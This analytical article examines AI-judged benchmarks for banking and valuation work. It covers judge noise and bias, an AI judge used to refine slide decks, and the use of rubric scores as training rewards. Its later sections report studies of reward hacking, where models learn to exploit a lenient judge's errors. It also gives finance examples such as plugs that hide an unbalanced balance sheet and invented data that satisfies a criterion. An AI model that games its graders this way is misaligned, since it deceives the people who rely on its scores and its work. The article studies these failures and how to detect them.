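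The juniors' results have the same problem. Fable 5 passed more of both the mechanical and the judgement criteria than the juniors did, triggered far fewer gates and completed more tasks, yet scored 12.6 points lower.

Lu and colleagues say that the same software marked people and agents. The agents' averages all stay within the formula's limits, so the human scores are probably the ones on a different scale. People may have received 100 points for each code check they passed. Marking Fable 5 that way would add perhaps 15 to 20 points, putting it slightly above the average junior but below every senior.

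The pass rates are a safer basis for comparison because they don't depend on how many points a pass earns. By pass rate, Fable 5 is level with senior analysts on mechanics. On judgement, it is 11 percentage points behind seniors and 19 ahead of juniors. The claim that most juniors outperform the best agent is doubtful until Lu and colleagues explain the scores.

### Better at building than at judging

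All 24 agents passed a larger share of the mechanical criteria than of the judgement criteria, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. The gap was 3.6 points for senior analysts, 26.7 for juniors and 20.5 for students, so the judgement criteria are not uniformly harder. Fable 5 had a gap of 15 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 13, which puts both between the senior and junior analysts.

The "judgement" group includes ten criteria that code can check, such as copying past revenue correctly and subtracting net debt. It also includes defining free cash flow correctly, which agents did in 98% of the cases where the criterion applied, and separating the spending that maintains a business from the spending that expands it, which they did in only 2% of cases. The gap would probably be wider if the group contained only judgements.

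Fable 5's valuation of the industrial company Emerson is typical. The balance sheet balanced, and no gate applied. The sensitivity table varied WACC and long-run growth, as textbook tables do. Under GAUGE, an industrial company's table should show the effect of sales volumes, prices or margins, so the judge gave it zero in all five votes. A banker could make the same criticism, because a client will ask what happens if orders fall. However, Lu and colleagues say that the task prompt had suggested WACC and growth as an example, although the prompt they print doesn't contain that suggestion. If the agent saw the suggestion, it lost marks for following it.

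Agents also use rounder discount rates than professionals do. Of the WACC figures in their workbooks, 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. Yet agents' rankings of companies by risk agreed with a professional's about as closely as two professionals' rankings agreed with each other (correlations of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.38). Agents seem to identify roughly which companies are risky but do less than professionals to derive a specific rate for each one.

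### Testing the ranges

A range that accepts almost any figure would be as unhelpful as a single right answer. Lu and colleagues tested for this by recalculating each industry's ranges without one company, then checking whether figures from the analysts covering that company fell inside. The ranges contained 82.4% of the WACC figures and 90.2% of the long-run growth rates.

They then moved each professional's figure up and down by multiples of the typical gap between analysts and checked whether the ranges rejected the altered figures:

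| Shift in WACC | Altered figures rejected |
|---|---|
| 147 basis points | 29.0% |
| 294 basis points | 57.9% |
| 441 basis points | 80.4% |

The ranges exclude most wild figures but include many poor ones. About four in ten shifts of 294 basis points pass, even though a shift of that size would raise a WACC of 8% to 10.94% and cut the value of a business growing at 2% a year by a third. GAUGE's actual WACC rule is somewhat stricter because it also requires a figure near the author's own.

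Setting a range for share prices was harder. A range made from the alternative valuations in one analyst's workbook contained 53.8% of other analysts' prices. A wider version contained 91.2%, but it also contained every price that Lu and colleagues had shifted downwards. GAUGE's four scored rules use multiples instead of either price range, and Lu and colleagues report no comparable test of the multiples.

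### Testing the judge

The AI judge affects the ranking far more than the ranges do. Without its 23 criteria, the rank correlation with the full results falls to 0.683, and Fable 5 keeps first place in only about 30% of resampled results.

Three experts marked 460 cases. The judge agreed with their consensus on 86.7% of them (kappa 0.81), and the experts agreed with one another on 89.4% (kappa 0.85). The judge did best on nearly mechanical points, at 91.2%, and worst on valuation, at 82.9%, where analysts also disagree most. Lu and colleagues received only these totals, not the individual verdicts, so they couldn't examine the cases the judge got wrong.

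The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked second among the agents it marked, and its developer, Anthropic, also made the top-scoring agent. Lu and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mark 96 of the workbooks again. The two judges gave the same mark 73.5% of the time and were within one grade 92.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave lower scores, by similar margins for Anthropic's agents (5.2 points) and the others (4.8). It also ranked Fable 5 first, above itself.

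Favouritism therefore doesn't explain Fable 5's lead. The two models could still share preferences that human experts don't have. The choice of judge also clearly affects how high the scores are, so an agent's five-point gain between two GAUGE results might come from a change of judge.

### Common practice as a standard

A range drawn from professional workbooks measures what analysts usually do, which may be wrong. In *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, Green, Hand and Zhang examined 120 DCFs by US brokers and found a median of three errors and four questionable judgements in each. Correcting a major error changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%.

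Many of the choices behind a WACC are also habits. Décaire and colleagues found that over 80% of analysts used the same number of years of data to estimate beta in all their reports, and kept to it when they moved to another firm. Analysts' own preferences explained 28% of the variation in beta for a given company, while their employer's house style explained 1%. An answer scored against a range built from such figures earns marks for sharing the profession's habits. These habits may be harmless on average, since Décaire and colleagues cite earlier evidence that analysts' discount rates predict share returns without bias, but that evidence doesn't justify any particular figure.

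Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a value inside the range is defensible, which is weaker than being correct. They call it defensible because professionals demonstrably use such values. Other GAUGE criteria assess reasoning, such as whether growth rates are based on the company's guidance or history, but the WACC rule checks only the number. An agent that picks 9% because it is a typical WACC gets the same marks on that rule as one that derives 9% from the company's debt and share price. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on GAUGE tasks, its valuation marks rose but its overall score did not.

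The WACC range also still depends on one workbook's author. If the author in the earlier example had used 12.5% instead of 8%, the range would shrink to between 8.76% and 10.5%. An agent with a WACC of 8% would then drop from full marks to a pass, even though its work and the company were the same. The final score would fall by only one point, and the industry limits prevent an eccentric author from moving the range far from normal practice. GAUGE has no industry limits for multiples and margins, so an eccentric author has more influence there.

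Only 65 companies had more than one analyst, so Lu and colleagues couldn't replace the single author with a panel for most tasks. They used those companies to set the width of the WACC range and to test it. Several independent valuations per task would be better, but each workbook can take an analyst up to 30 hours.

The participants came from the same commercial network as the workbooks, and Lu and colleagues didn't independently check their credentials. Seniors from that network may share conventions with the authors whose figures set the ranges. Too few marks depend on the ranges for this to explain much of the seniors' lead, but a study with analysts from other firms would be more convincing.

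### A format that suits machines

GAUGE requires a fixed layout, with exact sheet names and a source file for every assumption, so that its code can find each figure. Agents can follow such a specification exactly. People who build a workbook by hand in an unfamiliar layout are more likely to leave a source cell empty or type a number over a formula.

This may explain why seniors triggered gates more often than Fable 5 (17% compared with 10%). Lu and colleagues offer the same explanation and note that seniors still scored far higher overall. The pass rates on judgement support this point even if the human scores are on the wrong scale. The point is less reassuring for juniors and students, because nobody can tell how many of their gated faults a senior banker would have objected to.

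Real brokers' models do badly under the gates. Lu and colleagues originally planned that none of twelve such models should trigger a gate, but the models triggered several, partly because links to data terminals had broken and the brokers had combined several statements on one tab. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the format and kept the ceilings. They now test the code checks on models in GAUGE's own layout and use the brokers' files only to check the AI judge.

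The gates have also wrongly flagged agents' work. The missing-sources gate once required every number in the memo to appear in the assumptions file, including results that aren't assumptions, and it flagged 77% of workbooks. Lu and colleagues narrowed it and marked everything again. A similar error that affects mainly human workbooks would be harder to notice, since the benchmark has 165 human attempts and over a thousand by agents. An analyst could check by opening the six or so senior workbooks that triggered a gate and deciding whether each fault would matter to a client.

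## An AI judge used to improve banking presentations

If changing the judge can move a GAUGE score by five points, a developer who sees a five-point gain can't be sure the work improved. In September 2026, the developers of a system that writes banking presentations reported how they dealt with this problem. They used an AI judge to find faults in the system's decks, fixed the faults and had the new decks scored again. They later added more judges to find out how much of the gain was real.

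The developers trained no model in this project. They rewrote the prompts, templates and code around a 27-billion-parameter language model. The process still resembles reward optimisation, because a score guided what changed next, and it carries some of the same risk of reward hacking. The judge's instructions deny top marks for readiness to any deck with machine-sounding wording, so a rule that bans stock phrases could improve the verdict without improving the analysis. But people chose each change and could reject a bad one, whereas a model in training can learn to exploit its reward without anyone approving it.

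### What the system does and how the judge marked it

The decks support a bank's credit decisions or its advice to clients on financing and deals. In the system's original design, the language model does no arithmetic. A calculation engine gives every number a key in a reconciliation file, and the drafts cite numbers by key. A script compares each cited number with the file and stops the process if they differ. When a later review finds a fault, the system goes back to the step that caused it and regenerates all the documents instead of patching individual slides.

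For most of the development, the judge was Claude Opus, instructed to act as an investment bank's managing director. Its rubric has eight criteria worth 100 points in total. The criterion for consistency and auditability is worth 20. Four criteria are worth 15 each: whether the deck addresses the reader's problem, whether its message comes across in ten seconds, whether it says what to do, when, and who should do it, and whether the financial analysis has enough depth and scenarios. The story told by the slide titles is worth 10. The case for hiring this bank and the visual quality are worth 5 each.

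The judge also had to rate the deck as ready to send, ready after one round of corrections, or not fit to send. It then gave the developers a list of the five most serious defects to fix, each with a quotation, a page number and a precise correction.

The judge worked from images of the slides and their extracted text. It could recalculate a sum or notice that two pages gave different debt figures. It had no company accounts to check the figures against, so a wrong number used consistently throughout a deck could easily go undetected.

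The developers ran eight rounds on the same 17 deliverables. Opus's average score rose from 63.3 in round 1 to 76.8 in round 4, then stopped rising. It was 75.8 in round 7.

### How far a score moves when the deck doesn't

To learn what a gain of a few points means, the developers had Opus mark the same decks twice. They summarised the differences as the smallest change in one deck's score that noise alone would rarely produce:

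$$\text{Smallest detectable change} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s$$

Here *s* is the typical random error in a single score. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the error in both the old and the new score, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95% of purely random differences fall within it. For Opus the limit was 7.8 points, which implies an *s* of about 2.8.

Suppose two decks each score 70, and after some engineering work the first scores 75 and the second 80. The second has probably improved. The first may have too, but Opus could easily score an unchanged deck five points higher on a second reading. If the errors are independent, marking each version four times and averaging the scores would cut the limit for chance differences to 3.9 points, and the first deck's gain would then exceed it.

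An average over 17 decks varies less than a single score. If the errors are independent, a change of about 1.9 points in the average (7.8 ÷ √17) would be enough to indicate a real difference. The developers used a rougher, more cautious threshold of 3.2 points, and no change between rounds after round 4 exceeded it. They may have kept improving the decks in later rounds, but their main judge's scores could not show it.

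The four other judges with comparable second readings were noisier, with limits of 13.5 to 16.1 points per deck. This comparison somewhat favors Opus, because it saw the decks in the same groups both times while the others saw them reshuffled. One judge's scores on unchanged decks moved by 13 points between passes. A team that made a change between those two passes could have mistaken the shift for a large improvement, or discarded good work because of it.

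AI judges also score inconsistently on work other than slides. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models each scored the same answers 50 times, and 45% of the variation in scores was random noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 61% of cases.

### Judges that had not steered the work

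Even a perfectly repeatable judge could favor changes that match its own biases. One check is to use judges that had no influence on those changes. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes an earlier use of this check, in which models from other families re-scored answers from prompts that Llama 3.3 had helped select, and the preferred method kept its lead.

The deck developers assembled a panel of eight judges. Opus and Claude Sonnet had marked decks during development, and the other six had not. All eight scored the decks from rounds 1 and 7:

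| Judge | Round 1 | Round 7 | Gain | Decks that improved (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 63.3 | 75.8 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.4 | 75.5 | 10.1 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku | 81.1 | 86.7 | 5.6 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.3 | 91.5 | 11.2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.2 | 89.1 | 13.9 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 80.4 | 87.8 | 7.4 | 13 |
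| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8 | 93.4 | 8.6 | 11 |

Seven of these gains are smaller than the 13-point change on unchanged decks, so none of the seven would be convincing alone. All eight gains together are much better evidence, because if each judge's scale had drifted at random, all eight would have drifted upwards only about once in 256 times. The judges are not fully independent, which makes that figure less reliable, but drift is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

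Scores rose by an average of 9.1 points with the six new judges and 11.3 with the two used during development. Perhaps a little of the gain was specific to the development judges, but most of it was not. The gain could still reflect a bias that all these models share, such as favoring decks that explain everything at length.

### Agreement on progress, disagreement on the decks

The panel was far less useful for deciding which finished decks were good. Differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variance in the round 7 scores, while differences between decks accounted for only 14%. The remaining 27% combines noise with disagreements about particular decks.

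A bank could avoid the largest part by using one judge throughout, since a lenient judge is lenient to every deck. The share of the remaining variation that reflects the decks themselves would then be

$$\frac{14}{14+27} \approx 34\%$$

Averaging eight judges would divide the 27 by eight and raise the share to about 81%. This assumes the judges' disagreements are unrelated, which is doubtful because three of them are Claude models. The 14% may also be low because the system was producing decks of fairly even quality by round 7, leaving smaller differences for the judges to detect.

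Changing the judge affects absolute scores most. Sonnet gave the round 7 decks an average of 75.5, while Qwen gave the same decks an average of 93.4. On BankerToolBench, a rubric score of 80 best separated acceptable from unacceptable files, but such a threshold applies only to the rubric and judge used to set it. If it were applied here, the average deck would fail under Sonnet and pass under Qwen.

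The judges also differed on whether they would send a deck as is. Opus never gave that verdict in 153 records from the development phase, while Sonnet gave it in 7 of 34, always for decks that scored at least 92. When Opus marked 34 decks again, seven verdicts flipped between "after one round of corrections" and "no", all on decks that scored between 66 and 80. A process that used this verdict to ship or block decks would have treated about a fifth of them differently the second time.

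### Does the system beat the model on its own?

For comparison, the developers had the same 27-billion-parameter model write each deck directly from a short prompt. Seven judges scored both versions, and the system's decks scored 8.5 to 16.9 points higher on average. Each judge preferred the system's deck on at least 15 of the 17 deliverables.

Consistency and auditability accounted for nearly a third of the average lead, more than any other criterion. That fits a design in which software does the calculations and checks every cited number. But the developers did not test the parts separately, so the lead could come more from the templates or the review steps than from the calculation engine. A longer, stronger prompt didn't close the gap.

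Part of the system's lead came from presentation, because the directly written decks used a plain template. The system's template could also have revealed to a judge which decks it had produced. The developers therefore compared only the text. Their first attempt left in some identifying template material, so they removed it and ran the comparison again with five judges. The maximum score was now 95 because visual quality no longer counted, and the system's text led by between 20.4 and 33.6 points. All five judges preferred it on all 17 deliverables.

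The direction of the text comparison's result is convincing, but its size depends on the setup, so it doesn't show that the slides had obscured the system's strengths. Each judge read the competing versions in the same session, and a weak version may make a strong one look better. The developers had seen similar shifts when they mixed finished decks. Depending on the judge, the system's unchanged decks scored between 4.1 points lower and 5.4 points higher than in their original sessions. Length may matter too, since the system's median text ran to 4,996 words, compared with 2,061 for the model alone.

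### The contest with Claude Opus

For a bank choosing between this system and a stronger model, the relevant comparison is with Claude Opus writing the decks directly from the short prompt. The system lost nearly all of its lead in that comparison. With slides included, the average difference ranged from 2.1 points in Opus's favour to 4.3 points in the system's, depending on the judge. Most of the system's remaining advantage was in visual quality.

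On text alone, the differences ranged from 4.7 points in Opus's favour to 0.8 in the system's. The 4.7-point difference, from the Opus judge, was the only one whose margin of error excluded zero when the developers treated each deck as a separate piece of evidence. But the decks shared four grading sessions, and treating the sessions as the units gives a p-value of 0.25. This test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because four sessions allow only 16 combinations of plus and minus signs. Even if all four sessions had favoured the same side, the p-value would have been 2/16, or 0.125.

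The Opus judge may have preferred Opus's writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a judge can be over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output is its own, even if software can check the criterion objectively. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The deck results are compatible with such a bias but can't separate it from other explanations. They also don't prove that the system equals Opus, since a study with 17 deliverables could miss a difference that a bank would care about.

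### Practice cases and missing bankers

The developers tuned the system on these 17 deliverables and then evaluated it on the same 17, so some fixes may work only for those cases. Two experiments outside banking illustrate how much this can matter. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, also revised prompts using feedback from AI judges. Their best prompt raised the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.20 on the 24 tasks used to select it, but by only 0.08 on 500 tasks about new topics. They attribute the difference to picking the highest of several noisy scores on a small set of tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had AI agents rewrite their own harness for computing tasks. The average pass rate on tasks kept out of that process was 63.2% both before and after.

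In the second experiment, letting a model attempt a task five times and choose its best answer raised its pass rate on average, while rewriting the harness without a correctness check did not. This also suggests a fairer baseline for the deck system, which had gone through several rounds of improvement while its competitors got one attempt per deliverable. Opus might well have come out ahead if it had written five decks and submitted the best.

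The larger gap in the evidence is that no banker scored any of the decks for the study. Repeatable scores and agreement among judges don't make up for that, as *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, also warns. Slides are a particular worry. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with people's on 24 text files and 24 visual ones from real workplaces. The rank correlation was 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual files. With so few files, the visual result is compatible with no relationship at all, but that would still be a problem. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Gandalf, an open-source judge they had built, on BankerToolBench work, for which bankers' verdicts do exist. Gandalf erred most often on visual presentation, where it got 16.1% of the criteria wrong.

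A small set of decks scored by bankers would show whether a score of 76 from Opus reflects bankers' judgment. It would also separate changes in the judge from changes in the system. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this second use on other kinds of text by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set that people had already marked. Since those items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced model update in all 60 trial runs and never attributed it to the system.

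The deck developers likewise recommend scoring the same decks with both the old and new judges whenever the judge changes, and having human experts check the absolute scores before anyone trusts them. Outsiders can't do that check because the decks name banks and issuers and remain private.

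## What happens when the rubrics become training rewards

The developers of the deck-writing system could reject a bad change, but reinforcement learning has no such step. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) applied reinforcement learning to fields without checkable answers, using an AI judge's combined marks as the reward.

A rubric must meet more requirements as a training reward than as a benchmark. It must separate better attempts by the same model from worse ones, since the model learns only from differences in their scores. It must stay accurate on the outputs that training produces, which may differ from anything its developers tested. It must cover what professionals care about, because qualities that earn no points can decline during training. It also must not deduct points for defensible judgments, or the model will learn to reproduce one analyst's WACC rather than learn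 how to choose one.

### Four attempts at one valuation

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, and $A_i$ is its *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The original method also divides the advantage by the spread of the rewards, but a later variant, Dr. GRPO, does not.

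In a hypothetical group of four attempts at a DCF, the second is the workbook from the opening example, which passes nine of ten criteria but doesn't balance. The other three balance but miss several smaller criteria.

| Attempt | Partial credit | Advantage | Reward with a cap at 0.40 | Advantage with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Second (does not balance) | 0.79 | +0.14 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
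| Third | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.51 | −0.14 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Under partial credit, the average is 0.65 and the unbalanced workbook scores furthest above it, so training reinforces that workbook most. With the cap, the average drops to 0.55 and the workbook's advantage becomes negative. All-or-nothing marking gives all four attempts zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

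As in the opening example, a plug would get around the cap, raising the second attempt's reward to 1.00 and its advantage to +0.30.

GAUGE's AI judge marks a criterion against plugs, which are numbers inserted to force a balance sheet to balance, but a plug doesn't trigger any of the eight gates. When every criterion applies, a model that fails the plug criterion loses at most two points out of 100, while an unbalanced balance sheet triggers a gate that caps the score at 40. A model trained on this score could therefore gain almost as much by hiding the gap as by fixing the error. Lu and colleagues designed the gates for evaluation, where this matters less. Anyone who used GAUGE as a reward would probably need to add a gate for plugs.

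A long rubric doesn't guarantee that a model's attempts will differ in score enough for it to learn from them. Mercor lets anyone train on its 100 open APEX cases, but in the TPG case a single mistake can fail all ten criteria. A weak model would often score zero on every attempt at such a case, just as it would under all-or-nothing marking.

### Two small models trained on bankers' tasks

Lau and colleagues tested BankerToolBench as a source of training rewards with two open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B. They trained the models on 80 of the benchmark's tasks and held out 20, chosen at random.

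Producing and marking an attempt is slow, so Lau and colleagues collected every attempt before training began. Each model made 16 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, which took about 35 hours for the small model and 177 for the large one on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training calculations took the equivalent of less than six hours.

The models performed so poorly that their attempts gave them little to learn from. More than half of the attempts scored zero, and over 85% scored below 0.1. For Dr. GRPO, Lau and colleagues dropped every task on which all attempts earned the same reward, which left 60 tasks for the small model and 72 for the large one.

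They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. They paired the highest-scoring attempt with the lowest-scoring one, or with several if they tied for last. DPO then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here, $y_w$ is the better attempt and $y_l$ the worse one. The model in training gives an attempt with probability $\pi$, and the original model gives it with probability $\pi_0$. The function *σ* converts the bracket into a number between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the better attempt becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

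DPO doesn't use the size of the score gap, so a pair of attempts that scored 0.05 and 0 counts as much as one that scored 0.60 and 0. Since most attempts scored below 0.1, many pairs probably contrasted a poor file with no usable file.

Both methods raised the average score on the held-out tasks:

| | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| After Dr. GRPO | 0.13 | 0.12 |
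| After DPO | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The largest gain, which Lau and colleagues describe as 13-fold, is 12 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. The best of the trained models scores 14, compared with GPT-5.4's 58 on the full benchmark. Still, the rubric scores distinguished better attempts from worse ones well enough for weak models to improve on tasks outside the training set.

It is less clear what the models improved at. They may mainly have learned to produce a file the judge could open. If the judge wrongly passed 18.6% of unmet criteria, its usual rate, a file that met none of its criteria would still score about 0.19, higher than either trained model's score. The judge may be stricter with such poor files, and some of the gain is probably real, but these scores cannot show how much.

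Lau and colleagues compared training runs with different batch sizes by their scores on the 20 held-out tasks, and found that the largest batches worked best. Choosing settings this way slightly inflates the final scores.

### What "no evidence of reward hacking" rests on

Lau and colleagues inspected records of the trained models at work and saw more frequent tool use and no evidence of reward hacking. They don't report how many records they read, and they don't describe having bankers or a second judge grade the trained models' files. The same judge supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, so if the models had learned to exploit its errors, the resulting higher scores would have counted as improvement.

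The set-up also made reward hacking unlikely. All attempts were collected before training began, so a model could not try a trick, be rewarded for it and then refine it. It could only learn tricks that already appeared in those attempts.

The low starting score also matters, because a model that scores 1 out of 100 can gain points simply by finishing the job. By the time a model scores 60, it already has most of the easy points, and the rest are harder to earn properly than to fake. A better test would be to train a strong model on fresh attempts and have bankers examine its files as the reward rises.

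### Is 85% accuracy enough for a judge?

Lau and colleagues say their judge is good enough for training because its 88.2% accuracy exceeds a threshold of about 85%. They take that threshold from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models on short Python problems.

Each problem had three automatic tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, much like a share of rubric criteria. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues corrupted the rewards by reversing, with probability *p*, every pass and fail in each group of attempts. With clean rewards, Qwen3 8B at its best passed 90.1% of tests on new problems, up from 48.7% before training. At *p* = 10% it reached 88.6%, and results up to *p* = 15% stayed within two points of the clean ones. On multiple-choice science questions, even *p* = 30% did no visible harm.

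This kind of error is unusually mild. Reversing a group's marks reverses its advantages, so the average signal is

$$(1-p)\,A - p\,A = (1-2p)\,A$$

At *p* = 15%, the signal keeps 70% of its strength and still points in the right direction. The errors were also random and changed on every pass through the data, so no wrong answer consistently earned extra reward. An AI judge, however, repeats its mistakes. If it accepts a source note that names no document, it will probably do so again, and training will make such notes more common.

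Plesner and colleagues replaced the automatic tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge brought Qwen3 8B to 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the rewards from that judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They trained only once with each judge, so the exact figures are uncertain.

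The revised paper states that its experiments do not establish an accuracy threshold or robustness to persistent biases. The 85% bar therefore can't support the conclusion Lau and colleagues draw from it.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat false passes and false fails as separate error rates. Suppose a judge passes a share $\rho_0$ of the criteria that an attempt fails, and fails a share $\rho_1$ of those it meets. If *r* is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for a failed one, the expected mark is

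$$E[\text{mark}] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

When the error rates are the same for every attempt and criterion, subtracting the group average removes the first term. Real differences between attempts shrink but keep their direction. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct rewards for these errors and report that both improved training with artificial and real errors.

BankerToolBench's judge has very different error rates for different kinds of criteria:

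| | Technical correctness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Failed criteria that the judge passes | 13.2% | 39.6% |
| Met criteria that the judge fails | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Average reward for fixing a fault, as a share of its weight | 83% | 54% |

The last row is 1 minus the other two. Training on these marks would reward a model much less for correcting an ignored instruction than for correcting a technical fault of equal weight. The incentive weakens further if the model learns which ignored instructions the judge tends to miss, because it can then get nearly full marks without following them. Checking the judge's accuracy on the original test files will not reveal this change.

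### How training exploits a lenient judge

The best evidence on such changes comes from outside finance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data.

Two judges were compared, with all other settings kept the same. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a reference panel on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in the training.

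Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They counted a new pass as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
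| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the weaker judge's rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off, so most of the apparent progress was false. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

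These results make the 85% bar look riskier. A judge with 83% agreement, only slightly below the bar, failed badly in medicine. In the initial test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 4.8%. The published error rates for BankerToolBench's judge imply that it wrongly passes about 8% of all criteria. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because bankers, rather than AI models, set the standard for BankerToolBench. Still, it gives little reason to assume that the banking judge would remain reliable under long training.

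Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to analyse 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three groups. The examples in the last column are invented equivalents from finance:

| How the judge went wrong | Share | What it could look like in a banking task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Each forecast needs a source and a reason, but the workbook gives only sources |
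| Treated missing content as present | 34.6% | A memo must warn of refinancing risk, but it only lists when the loans fall due |
| Accepted something related but imprecise | 29.4% | A slide must show net debt, but it shows total debt |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges. Splitting compound requirements into separate criteria should help with the largest group of errors. Lau and colleagues did something similar when they had a language model flag criteria that combined several checks or repeated one another.

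### Better rubric scores for worse answers

Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong things if the rubric left out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the model trained with the stronger judge. AI judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers when they didn't.

The trained model improved mainly in completeness, while its factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality declined. Many criteria were about whether an answer mentioned something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong. Their evidence is a correlation, so other causes are possible.

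No independent experts compared the answers, so the finding depends on the AI judges' preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's marking of individual criteria against human graders in medicine and science. Its accuracy was within the range of agreement among people on HealthBench and PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues' 2025 collection of expert rubrics for professional questions in finance and law. This supports the panel's use of rubrics but is weaker support for its overall preferences, which matter more here.

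Banking rubrics could have the same weakness. In BankerToolBench, every criterion has a positive weight, so an unnecessary tab or a padded slide doesn't lower the score unless a criterion forbids it. If a criterion requires trial results for every drug, the table with invented results described earlier would pass, while a table that leaves unknown results blank would fail. Unless the judge also checks the sources, training on such a criterion would teach the model to invent data.

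### Catching the problem early, or preventing it

In all four main runs, the training judge's rewards were at or near their highest at the final checkpoint, so they gave no warning to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the model see the rubric, collect the answers it then writes, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

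$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{task and rubric})\bigr]$$

The average is per token, the small unit of text a language model produces. A value near zero means the model already writes as if it could see the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer could therefore stop training near the best point without paying for three frontier judges. But the measure uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't be expected to reveal anything the rubric omits.

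Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge, which let them see when a model began to exploit them. They studied how easily a model discovers each bias and how much it can gain from it. They also tried an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. A bank could plant a bias in a finance judge in the same way, for example by making it pass any balance sheet that has an "other liabilities" line.

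*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every attempt at a task on the same remaining criteria. This makes it harder for a model to raise its reward with a fixed template.

Randomly removing criteria could backfire in finance, where a few criteria matter far more than the rest. If the balance-sheet criterion were removed for one step, the unbalanced workbook in the invented group would pass all the remaining criteria and score 1.00. Developers could avoid this by never removing the gates or critical criteria, but the plug would then earn as much reward as before.

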